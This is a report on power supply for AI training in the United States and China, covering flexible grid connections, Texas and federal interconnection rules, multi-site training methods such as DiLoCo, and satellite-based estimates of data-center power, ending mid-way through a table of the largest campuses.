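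One example is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, a region with abundant coal and wind power where Chinese planners have steered data centers for years. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023. By August 2026 the campus had three working AI buildings with 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which relies mainly on satellite images. The site was about as large as xAI's first Memphis cluster but had only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

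In the same data, Horinger has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and needs 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100-equivalent. A real H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and networking, and Nvidia's B200 needs about 0.85 kilowatts for the same computation. Huawei therefore needs roughly two and a half times as much power as a developer with B200s.

A building due to open in early 2028 may be less power-efficient. Epoch AI expects it to use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips and to add 135 MW of power but only 37,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. These ratios use peak speed with 8-bit numbers, and the newer chips may perform better in real training than this suggests.

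China has enough electricity to make up for inefficient chips, but extra power cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Only about 76% of server racks in the Horinger district are occupied, according to the local rate Epoch AI uses in its estimate. Some empty racks are normal in any data center, and the rate covers sites other than Huawei's, but in a power shortage, chips would be waiting for electricity instead.

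Evidence from one campus may not apply to all of China, and Chinese companies also train on Nvidia chips. The evidence is strongest for developers who depend on Huawei, for whom another gigawatt at Horinger would not allow a larger training run before 2028. After that, much depends on how fast Chinese memory production grows. If it caught up while American grid connection queues stayed as long as they are now, the difference in electricity supply between the two countries would begin to matter.

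## 2025 and 2026: flexible connections and new rules for large consumers

A developer can also get grid power sooner by agreeing to use less of it when supply is short. In February 2025, researchers at Duke University estimated that the American grid had room for 76 GW of new consumers on these terms, almost 13 times the 6 GW that Epoch AI expected the largest training run of 2030 to need. By December 2026, Texas required new large consumers to be ready for emergency cuts, but the federal rules that would let them connect earlier in exchange for flexibility were still proposals.

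### The Duke study

A grid operator needs enough power plants and lines for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year, and much of that equipment is idle the rest of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues estimated how much new demand this idle capacity could serve. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in the 22 largest balancing authorities, the areas in which one operator keeps supply and demand equal. Together these areas account for 95% of American demand.

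For each area, the researchers took the highest summer and winter demand on record as the level planners were already prepared to meet. They added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the seasonal peak, they assumed the new load would drop by the excess. The curtailment rate is the energy cut this way, as a share of what the new load would use running nonstop all year.

At an average curtailment rate of 0.25%, the grid could take 76 GW of new load, about 10% of its peak demand. At 1%, it could take 126 GW. The available capacity varies by region. Good reports that at a rate of 0.5%, PJM could add 18 GW, the Midwestern operator MISO 15 GW, and Texas and the Southwest Power Pool 10 GW each. PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW to its peak between 2024 and 2030, so flexibility at that rate would cover only about 60% of the growth.

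For a 1 GW campus, the rates work out as follows.

| Curtailment rate | New US load | Energy given up per year | Equivalent full shutdown | Hours with some cut | Average cut in those hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 21,900 MWh | 22 hours | 85 | 260 MW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 43,800 MWh | 44 hours | 177 | 250 MW |
| 1% | 126 GW | 87,600 MWh | 88 hours | 366 | 240 MW |

Epoch AI describes the 76 GW case as throttling chips for 22 hours a year. The cuts are equivalent to 22 hours without any power, but the study spreads them over about 85 hours because most are partial. The new load keeps at least half its power in nearly nine out of ten of those hours. An average cut lasts 1.7 hours, so the campus would face about 50 a year.

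The room for new load runs out faster than the average curtailment rates suggest. Increasing the new load from 76 to 126 GW raises the curtailed energy almost sevenfold. If the last 50 GW had to absorb all the extra cuts, its curtailment rate would be about 2%, equivalent to nearly eight days of full shutdown a year.

### Whether training can comply

Fifty short interruptions a year are few for a training cluster. Meta's Llama 3 run had about fifty a week. A planned pause does less damage than a failure because the cluster can save its progress just before stopping and lose almost no work. Even if all 22 hours of shutdown fell within a single 100-day run, they would lengthen it by less than 1%.

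Instead of pausing a run, the operator can lower the chips' clock speed, which usually reduces power by more than it reduces computing speed. All the chips in a run have to slow down together. Batteries could cover an average cut without slowing the run. Covering a cut of 260 MW for 1.7 hours takes about 440 MWh of storage, and covering a full shutdown of the same length would take almost four times as much. A campus with its own gas turbines can switch to them, as xAI did at Colossus.

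Idling a campus for a small part of the year costs far less than opening it late. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt each year, a 1 GW campus costs $8.5 billion a year, so idling it 0.25% of the time wastes about $21 million. Opening it six months earlier would bring in $5 billion to $6 billion, based on SemiAnalysis' revenue figures for rented computing capacity.

There is little evidence from real clusters. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the startup Emerald AI cut the power draw of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours during peak demand. The cut was about as deep as the average in the Duke study and lasted longer. However, the cluster probably drew less than half a megawatt, and it ran a mixture of jobs. The software slowed or paused the jobs that could wait and protected the rest. A cluster devoted to one training run would have to slow or pause the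 whole run.

Google reduced machine-learning work during three grid events for a utility in Omaha, Nebraska, but did not publish the size of the cuts. In August 2025 it signed agreements to do the same for Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. Inference is harder to interrupt than training, although a company can sometimes send users' requests to another region. A campus that first trains models and later serves customers may therefore become less flexible.

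### Local lines, maintenance and trust

The Duke study compares each region's total demand with its past peak and does not model the power lines inside the region. A campus in an area with gigawatts of spare generation may therefore still have no line that can deliver that power. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that their result does not remove the need for new power plants and lines.

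In the earlier schedule for a new 1 GW campus, a regional shortage of generation delays full power until the end of 2031, when a new gas plant is ready. A flexible campus might start in mid-2030, once its transformers arrive. If the existing lines can carry its load in most hours, it could also start before the utility finishes the upgrades, but it cannot start without a substation.

Owners take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance in spring and fall, when demand is normally low, so those seasons also have less spare capacity than they appear to. Data centers use nearly the same amount of power all year, and PJM's Christopher Pilong told a federal conference that this makes those months harder to manage, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). The Duke researchers set their limits by summer and winter peaks, so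 they may have missed some of the hours when a data center would have to cut its power use.

Grid operators also doubt that customers will reduce their electricity use when asked. An operator that counts on a 500 MW reduction and doesn't get it may have to black out homes. The proposed solution is to rely on equipment, such as breakers that the utility controls, instead of customers' promises.

Data centers can also endanger the grid when they cut their demand without coordination. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power within moments of a fault on a transmission line, and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand. PJM has proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

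### The Texas law

In June 2025, Texas enacted Senate Bill 6, which sets rules for emergency power cuts to new consumers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders blackouts. If ERCOT expects such an emergency, it can also tell sites with large backup generators to run them or use less power. A separate program pays consumers that volunteer to reduce demand at a day's notice.

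These powers are for rare emergencies, whereas the Duke study assumes dozens of cuts in an ordinary year. The law protects other customers from blackouts but does not by itself let a data center connect sooner. Texas already connects new power plants on flexible terms. Other regions offer power plants a similar choice, but developers have requested the slower, guaranteed service for 87% of the capacity in those regions' queues, according to Works in Progress. Plants without that service lose the payments for being available at peak times. Data centers don't receive these payments, so more of them may choose flexibility.

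The law is also meant to discourage speculative requests. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, prove that it controls the site, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. It must also show a financial commitment. The state's utility commission proposed setting this at $50,000 of security per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus, which is small compared with the price of the campus's chips. Applicants still filed another 198 GW of requests in the first quarter of 2026, so the law did not quickly shrink the queue.

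### The federal proceeding

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the federal energy regulator, FERC, to consider standard national procedures for connecting large consumers. In June 2026, FERC instead ordered the regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the order as less than the administration wanted but still a "short leash" for the operators. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act.

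The order to PJM, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. A separate case covers sites that share a connection with a power plant. FERC preliminarily found PJM's rules inadequate in several ways, including that they offered nothing to customers willing to limit their use of the grid.

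FERC pointed to two kinds of service it had already told PJM to create for data centers beside power plants. The first is an interim connection that the operator can interrupt until the network upgrades are finished. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that without it, a large data center would probably have to wait for every upgrade. The second is a permanent connection for a fixed number of megawatts. For example, a 1 GW campus with 600 MW of its own turbines could contract for only 400 MW from the grid. Both services require controls that physically keep the customer's draw within the agreed limit.

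FERC also wants faster studies for a new power plant built to serve a nearby data center. If the plant's output always matches the data center's demand and the two are no more than about two substations apart, they have little effect on the rest of the grid, so the operator only has to study the local effects. FERC has already accepted such a process in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains.

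The major grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November 2026 (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). PJM wants to study new power plants and large consumers together in one year instead of two. Its plan includes the new services for flexible customers, and applicants would provide money and proof of readiness earlier (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). PJM requested a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

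### PJM's rejected plan

PJM had earlier tried to make flexibility compulsory for some customers. Its board decided that new large consumers should either bring their own generating capacity or accept power cuts at PJM's request, according to RTO Insider. This was milder than Ireland's rule that new sites must bring their own power. PJM's independent market monitor wanted large consumers to wait in a queue until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them, which was closer to the Irish approach. FERC denied the monitor's complaint.

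On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected most of the board's plan too. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision differs from FERC's June order because the two concern different shortages. The services FERC asked for in June deal with limits on transmission, which it regulates, and customers can choose whether to take them. PJM's plan would have imposed cuts on customers because the region was short of generation, and planning generation is a matter for the states. The decision left such cuts largely to the 13 states in PJM's area and Washington, D.C., which may adopt different rules.

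PJM also planned an emergency purchase of new generating capacity. In late September, FERC suspended the plan for five months and called for a hearing on who would pay and what collateral they would have to post, according to Troutman Energy Report. By November, the planned purchase had shrunk from 6,800 MW to possibly as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large consumers' demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). This fall of up to 91% within months supports the view that many of the data centers in utilities' forecasts will never be built.

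### Who pays for the upgrades

When a utility builds a line for a new data center, it normally spreads the cost across all its transmission customers. If the data center never opens, the other customers pay for a line they did not need. In its June order, FERC proposed a cost recovery agreement to prevent this. The company that buys transmission service for the data center, usually its utility, would guarantee a minimum payment based on the megawatts it requested and post enough security to cover that payment. FERC did not set an amount per megawatt.

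Some utilities have gone further under state rules. Since 2025, AEP Ohio has made new data centers above 25 MW pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Requests to connect in its area then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. The minimum payment evidently screened requests much better than Texas's study fee did.

Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC's order did not change how PJM divides the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC had said it did not intend to change the existing methods. Its proposed agreement therefore protects households if a planned data center is not built, but they may still pay part of the cost of upgrades for one that is. PJM's November plan would show states which upgrades data centers had caused, so that the states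 could bill the data centers.

Households also pay for generating capacity, because electricity suppliers pass its cost on to customers. In PJM's area, suppliers' capacity payments rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. Works in Progress attributes much of the increase to power plants stuck in the queue. Flexible connections should reduce the cost of both lines and plants, since a data center that stays off the grid at peak hours needs fewer new ones. But households would benefit little if data centers took the early connection and then moved to full service, as the interim arrangement allows.

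### RAND's estimates for 2030

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates how much capacity a wider set of reforms could add. The researchers began with 66 barriers and kept the 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030.

| Reform | Added capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Faster permits and use of federal land | 16 to 54 GW |
| Faster connection of power plants, including reuse of existing connections | 65 to 130 GW |
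| Better use of existing transmission lines | 0 to 7 GW or more |
| Backup and on-site generation, and demand cuts in emergencies | 11 to 106 GW |
| All together | 92 to 297 GW |

Connection reform has the largest estimate, and even its low figure is above the high figure for permits. Much of the gain would come from adding generators or batteries at existing power plants that do not use their full connection. This avoids the usual study and sometimes the wait for a new transformer.

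The estimates for backup generation and emergency cuts, which come closest to the Duke study's idea, differ almost tenfold. The result depends on how many data centers take part and whether regulators let them. Many backup generators burn diesel, and air permits limit how long they may run.

RAND warns that all its figures are uncertain. The total is a simple sum of the four ranges, although the reforms depend on each other. Faster permits, for example, add little if the new plants wait years to connect. Even so, the low end of the total, 92 GW, is well above the roughly 50 GW that EPRI's white paper forecast for all American AI in 2030. But data centers would have to share the new capacity with other customers, and RAND's estimates assume that policymakers act quickly.

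## 2023 to 2026: one training run across several data centers

Flexible connections can get a campus more power from its local grid, but few grids can supply one customer with several gigawatts on any terms. Spreading a training run over several campuses reduces the power a developer needs from each grid. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that one developer could gather 2 to 45 GW by 2030, assuming training could be spread this way. In October 2025, it published a design for a 10 GW run across 23 sites, in which the network added less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. By late 2026, though, all known training runs across distant campuses were well below frontier scale.

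### Data parallelism

A model learns from its training data in batches. After each batch, the training software calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The gradient shows which way to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions. The software makes a small change in that direction and moves on to the next batch.

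With data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process a different part of the same batch. They then combine their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Two campuses can split a batch the same way two groups of chips in one building do, and a larger campus can take a larger part. Developers also split the model itself between chips, but usually within a site, where connections are fastest.

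*Agora* (2026) lists what ordinary large-scale training relies on: fast connections with a fixed layout, identical chips, and hardware that has one owner and seldom fails. A company that lays its own fiber between its own campuses can keep most of this. The main difference is that combining the gradients takes longer:

synchronization time = fiber length × 5 microseconds per km + gradient bits ÷ bandwidth

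The first term is the time a signal takes to travel through the fiber, at about two-thirds the speed of light. The second is the time to send the gradient, which depends on how many bits per second the link can carry. A developer can shorten the second by buying more fiber and switches, but can shorten the first only by choosing sites closer together.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

The design places data centers next to 23 gas plants in nine eastern states, from Wisconsin to Georgia. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, for a total of 10 GW. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland has the most, because it generates only about 2% of what it could in a year.

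These figures are annual averages. The plants have little spare capacity when demand peaks, so the data centers would need flexible connections. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that these particular plants could provide so much capacity, and uses them as a rough guide to where power is available.

Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, containing 3.7 million chips in total. In 100 days at 30% utilization, the chips could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run at the time. That is a quarter of what Epoch AI had forecast for the largest run of 2030, but the design uses 2025 chips.

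The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, 36 times as many as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. It uses only 4 trillion of them for each token (a word or part of a word) and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. This design makes the test hard for the network because the amount of arithmetic depends on the 4 trillion parameters in use, while the sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. Epoch AI also assumes that the whole run is pretraining, although in practice much of the computing would go to work that is easier to divide between sites.

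Larger batches let the sites synchronize less often, but beyond a critical size, adding tokens to a batch hardly improves the gradient. In published experiments, this size grew with the square root of the amount of training data. Epoch AI extrapolated from these results and estimated a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens for the run. The run would then have 1.8 million batches and would have to process each in 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days.

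Epoch AI wanted synchronization to take no more than 5% of that time, or about 240 milliseconds (ms). The fiber connects the sites in a ring 4,800 km long. Each site adds its own gradient to the one it receives from its neighbor and passes the sum on, until every site has the total. The sites split the gradient into pieces and send them in both directions, so all the links are in use at once and each carries about one full gradient each way.

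At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). A link of 6 petabits per second sends it in 192 ms. The signal takes 24 ms to travel 4,800 km, for a total of 216 ms, which Epoch AI rounds to 220. The switches add less than 1 ms. If all the chips sat idle during every synchronization, a 100-day run would take four to five days longer. The actual delay would be shorter, because the sites can send part of the gradient while they calculate the rest.

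Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but on land it is fairly cheap.

| Item | Quantity and price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Underground installation | 4,800 km at $53,300 | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing | 4,800 km at $6,700 | $32 million |
| Switches | about 240 at each of 23 sites, at $21,600 | $119 million |
| Total | | about $410 million |

Epoch AI estimates that the data centers would cost $90 billion to build and the racks another $150 billion. The network would therefore add about 0.5% to the cost of construction and less than 0.2% to the combined cost of construction and racks.

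### Slower links and smaller batches

The table below repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The last column is the worst case, in which the chips do no work while the sites synchronize.

| Change to the design | Time per batch | Synchronization | Delay to a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 216 ms | 4.5 days |
| Half the bandwidth | 4.8 s | 408 ms | 8.6 days |
| Half the batch size | 2.4 s | 216 ms | 9.1 days |
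| Half of both | 2.4 s | 408 ms | 17 days |
| Twice the length of fiber | 4.8 s | 240 ms | 5.1 days |
| Batches of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 216 ms | 79 days |

Halving the bandwidth would save only about $75 million, because the trench costs the same however much fiber it holds. It would also add four days of waiting, which would waste more than $400 million of the racks' value if they last four years. A developer would therefore have good reason to pay for the faster network. Halving the batch size is also manageable, because doubling the bandwidth, for about $150 million, would bring the delay back to about five days.

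Much smaller batches would make the design impractical. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens, and at that size the 100-day run could take almost 80 days longer. Even with unlimited bandwidth, signal travel time alone would add nine days. The design therefore depends less on the fiber than on Epoch AI's extrapolation that batches 17 times as large as DeepSeek's would still be useful. That is plausible for a run with over 100 times as much training data, but it goes far beyond the experiments it is based on.

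Doubling the length of the ring adds only about half a day, so a developer could choose sites almost anywhere in the country based on their power supply.

### DiLoCo: synchronizing less often

A developer can also let the sites work independently for longer, at some cost in quality. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, described the best-known method. Each site starts from the same shared model and trains its own copy for hundreds of batches. It then compares its copy with the shared model, and the sites average the differences:

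Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_shared − θ_site)

Here M is the number of sites and θ the model's parameters. A second optimization step updates the shared model, treating Δ as a gradient. This step has momentum, so it carries over part of the previous updates. All the sites then continue from the new shared model.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on models of 60 to 400 million parameters, training eight copies of each and synchronizing them every 500 steps. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

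If the sites in the 10 GW design synchronized every 500 batches, or about every 40 minutes, they could keep within the 5% limit with links 600 times slower than the original ones, at about 10 terabits per second. A single pair of fibers can carry five times that. The developer would save little money if it still had to dig the trench, but it might be able to lease existing fiber and avoid the permits for a new route.

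The drop in quality depends on the number of copies and the size of the model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with data parallelism on the same training data. The table shows how much DiLoCo changed the model's prediction error, or "loss", when the copies synchronized every 30 steps.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
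|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

From these results, Charles and colleagues predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would do better than data parallelism for models above several billion parameters. They confirmed this with models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

A 1% increase in loss is serious because reducing loss even slightly takes a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same experiments to estimate that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. At that rate, 10 GW spread over eight sites would produce a model no better than 6.7 GW on one campus. With conventional synchronization over dedicated fiber, the penalty is at most 5% in Epoch AI's design. A developer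 that can afford the fiber should therefore prefer it, unless the penalty for using multiple copies is much smaller for frontier models. The table suggests that this penalty shrinks as models grow, but the largest model in the table is far smaller than a frontier model.

Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulated training across more sites and found that it becomes less efficient as sites are added and the links between them get slower.

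### Decoupled DiLoCo

With the original DiLoCo, the sites still wait for each other at every synchronization, so one failure can stop them all. Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026). Each group of chips, called a "learner", trains without interruption. A separate program, the "syncer", runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared model.

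In the experiments, the syncer divides the model into 24 pieces and updates one at each step. It collects that piece from the learners that are ready and, if there is time to spare, waits briefly for slower ones. It then takes an average that gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and sends the new version back while the learners keep training. If a learner fails, the others continue without it. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current model from one of the others.

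To test this, the researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average, so a chip failed somewhere in the cluster every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism, even when data parallelism could continue with fewer chips after a failure. The assumed failure rate is high, since Meta's Llama 3 cluster had about one interruption for every six years of chip time.

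Douillard, Rush and colleagues also compared the quality of the finished models. The scores are averages over seven text benchmarks and seven vision benchmarks, from training runs with eight learners and no failures.

| Parameters | Text, data parallel | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data parallel | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
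| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Decoupled DiLoCo matched the other method on text but was slightly worse on vision at every model size, although the paper describes the two as equal. The difference on vision disappeared with more training, and after 1 trillion tokens the 5-billion-parameter models scored 58.7 and 58.8. That run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for Grok 4. Quality fell slightly with 16 learners, fewer than the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design.

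In a simulation with eight data centers and one-second steps, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time required 183 gigabits per second of bandwidth for the 5-billion-parameter model with data parallelism, but 3 with Decoupled DiLoCo. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 16 reduced Decoupled DiLoCo's requirement to 0.75 and hardly affected quality in a separate test.

The team then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in different parts of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can provide. Training was about as fast as on a single site and more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization over the same links. The paper calls the comparison with conventional synchronization "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved extra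 bandwidth for the conventional run. That comparison is therefore not evidence against Epoch AI's design, in which the developer builds a network for the purpose.

Decoupled learners can also join for part of a run. The researchers imitated a daily cycle in which more chips become available at certain hours. In one experiment, doubling the number of learners during those hours cut the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model by 25%. With data parallelism, the extra chips increased training time by 2%. The researchers were thinking of idle chips, but a developer could also use the technique on a campus that has ample power only at night.

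Other researchers have tried to reduce the remaining drawbacks of distance. *FoMoE* (2026) divides a model's parameters between the sites, so that no site has to hold the whole model. It applies to models that, like the one in Epoch AI's design, use only some of their parameters for each token. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) proposes equipment that adds up the sites' updates inside the network, which would let training stay closer to conventional synchronization.

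### Training runs across several sites

| Run | Year | Where it took place | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 2023 | Several Google data centers | Not disclosed |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | Three continents, over the internet | 10 billion |
| Nvidia's test | 2025 | Two data centers 1,000 km apart | 340 billion |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Several Google buildings, probably close together | Not disclosed |
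| Decoupled DiLoCo test | 2026 | Four regions of the United States | 12 billion |
| Academic test | 2026 | Supercomputers in Finland, the United States and the Netherlands | 0.6 billion |

Google is the only developer known to have used several data centers for a series of leading models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) adds Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to the list of models trained this way. It also shows a group of Google data centers in Iowa and Nebraska, about 100 km across. A signal takes only half a millisecond to cross that distance.

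Google has published few details about these runs. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighboring buildings, possibly all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio, and estimates their power at 20 to 200 MW, most likely about 40 MW. xAI had already supplied 150 MW to a single site, so a shortage of power was probably not why Google split the run. The Gemini runs are good evidence that data parallelism works between buildings, but they do little to show that it can relieve a power shortage.

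Nvidia's test in May 2025 is closer to Epoch AI's design because it used conventional data parallelism across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Its model was also much larger than the others whose size is known. But Epoch AI describes it only as a test and does not say how long the training lasted.

The runs over the internet have a different purpose, which is to pool chips that belong to many owners. The groups behind them accept slow connections. In INTELLECT-1, each participant trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes synchronizing. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. It thought the methods could work at frontier scale but doubted that these groups could gather enough chips this decade. The academic test had a similar motive. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026)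 explains that no single public supercomputer allots researchers enough time to train a frontier model.

Microsoft has the most ambitious plan, a network that would let one training run use data centers in several regions. These include its "Fairwater" campuses in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, which are more than 1,000 km apart. In May 2026, the Wisconsin campus had the computing capacity of about 450,000 H100s and the Atlanta campus about 370,000, according to Epoch AI's data. Their combined capacity was slightly more than the 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus, then the largest single campus. Epoch AI expects the pair to reach 1.6 million by February 2027, about one and a half times the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2.

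So a run that used both campuses fully would be larger than any single site could support. But in June 2026 Epoch AI wrote that linking several campuses into one cluster was still uncommon and had been demonstrated only below frontier scale. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, from August, calls training across data centers "more commonplace", but its two examples are the first Gemini and INTELLECT-1. Developers rarely say where they train their models, so they may have done more than they have disclosed.

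### Why developers still prefer large campuses

Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to link distant ones only when they have no other way to get the power. Long links can fail, and engineers have to schedule work, save progress and recover from failures across many sites. A method that works across several sites also works on one campus, but the reverse is not always true. If a better training method needs much more communication, the owner of 23 scattered sites may be unable to use it.

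Building many sites also takes more approvals. In Epoch AI's design, the developer would have to deal with local authorities and utilities in nine states, find workers and materials in each place, and get permission to lay fiber across state borders. American towns often refused data centers in 2026, so some of the 23 applications would probably fail. A single campus needs only one community's consent, although a refusal there stops the whole project.

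Utilities may accept smaller customers more readily. A utility that builds lines and power plants for a 10 GW campus could lose a lot of money if the AI company goes bankrupt, but it could probably find another customer for a few hundred megawatts. One of the strongest American transmission routes, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, carries only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus on the grid would need more than one such route.

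Smaller sites may not connect much sooner. Epoch AI notes that connection requests above 200 MW take longer than smaller ones, with waits of more than 55 months, but every site in its design exceeds 200 MW. The developer would also have 23 applications in the queues instead of one.

Data parallelism lets a run start before all the sites are ready, and one missing site of average size would reduce the computing capacity by only about 4%. If a local grid runs short of power, the site there can process a smaller part of each batch, or none, and the other sites can process the rest.

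Developers have so far been able to plan very large single sites. Crusoe has said that the 1.8 GW campus it is building in Wyoming could eventually expand to 10 GW. Epoch AI expects linked sites to become the better choice above about 10 GW, with each site supplying between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. It concludes that power is unlikely to slow the growth of AI training significantly. The option of linking sites supports this conclusion where the constraint is the power available at one campus, because the network is affordable and adds little delay. It offers weaker support where the constraint is the wait for power, because each smaller site still needs a substation, transformers and a connection agreement.

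## 2024 to 2026: what was built, and whether power was the limit

Developers have had little reason to link distant campuses, because their single campuses have kept growing. From August 2024 to November 2026, the IT power of the largest AI campus rose from 237 MW to 1,246 MW, and its computing capacity rose about eighteenfold. In the same period, Meta built buildings it could not yet power. Analysts disagree about whether cases like this are exceptions or whether an electricity shortage has slowed the whole industry.

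### Measuring a campus from above

Few companies publish how much power their campuses use, so most of the evidence comes from a public database that Epoch AI opened in November 2025. The first version covered 13 American sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW.

Almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits the power of the computers inside it. The researchers find chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, estimate how much heat they can remove, and compare the result with permits and company statements. If they know how many chips a site has, they multiply that number by the power each chip's server draws, which is more reliable.

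The method worked well at xAI's second Memphis campus. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW of computers. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later reported about 210 MW for the site's first cluster in a stock market filing. Some sites are harder to measure. A chiller's capacity can be half or twice the estimate, depending on its fan speed, and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has no external chillers because it cools its servers with outside air.

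Start dates are harder to estimate than sizes, because a building can look finished from above and still be idle. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't ready. In April 2026, the first version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four running buildings at Abilene, Texas, and put the site's facility power at 0.6 GW. On 22 April, Oracle, which owns the chips there, wrote that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. The next day Epoch AI updated its report, which now gives 0.3 GW.

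Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and 80% of its dates to be within six months. The true IT power of Colossus 2 could easily be from 890 to 1,740 MW, a range wide enough to change the ranking. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that research firms disagree about which campuses are the largest. The figures are also for capacity, and an AI data center typically draws 60 to 80% of its capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance.

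### A record that doubled every ten months

| Date | Campus with the most power | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 278 MW | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 MW | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW | 686,000 |
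| June 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
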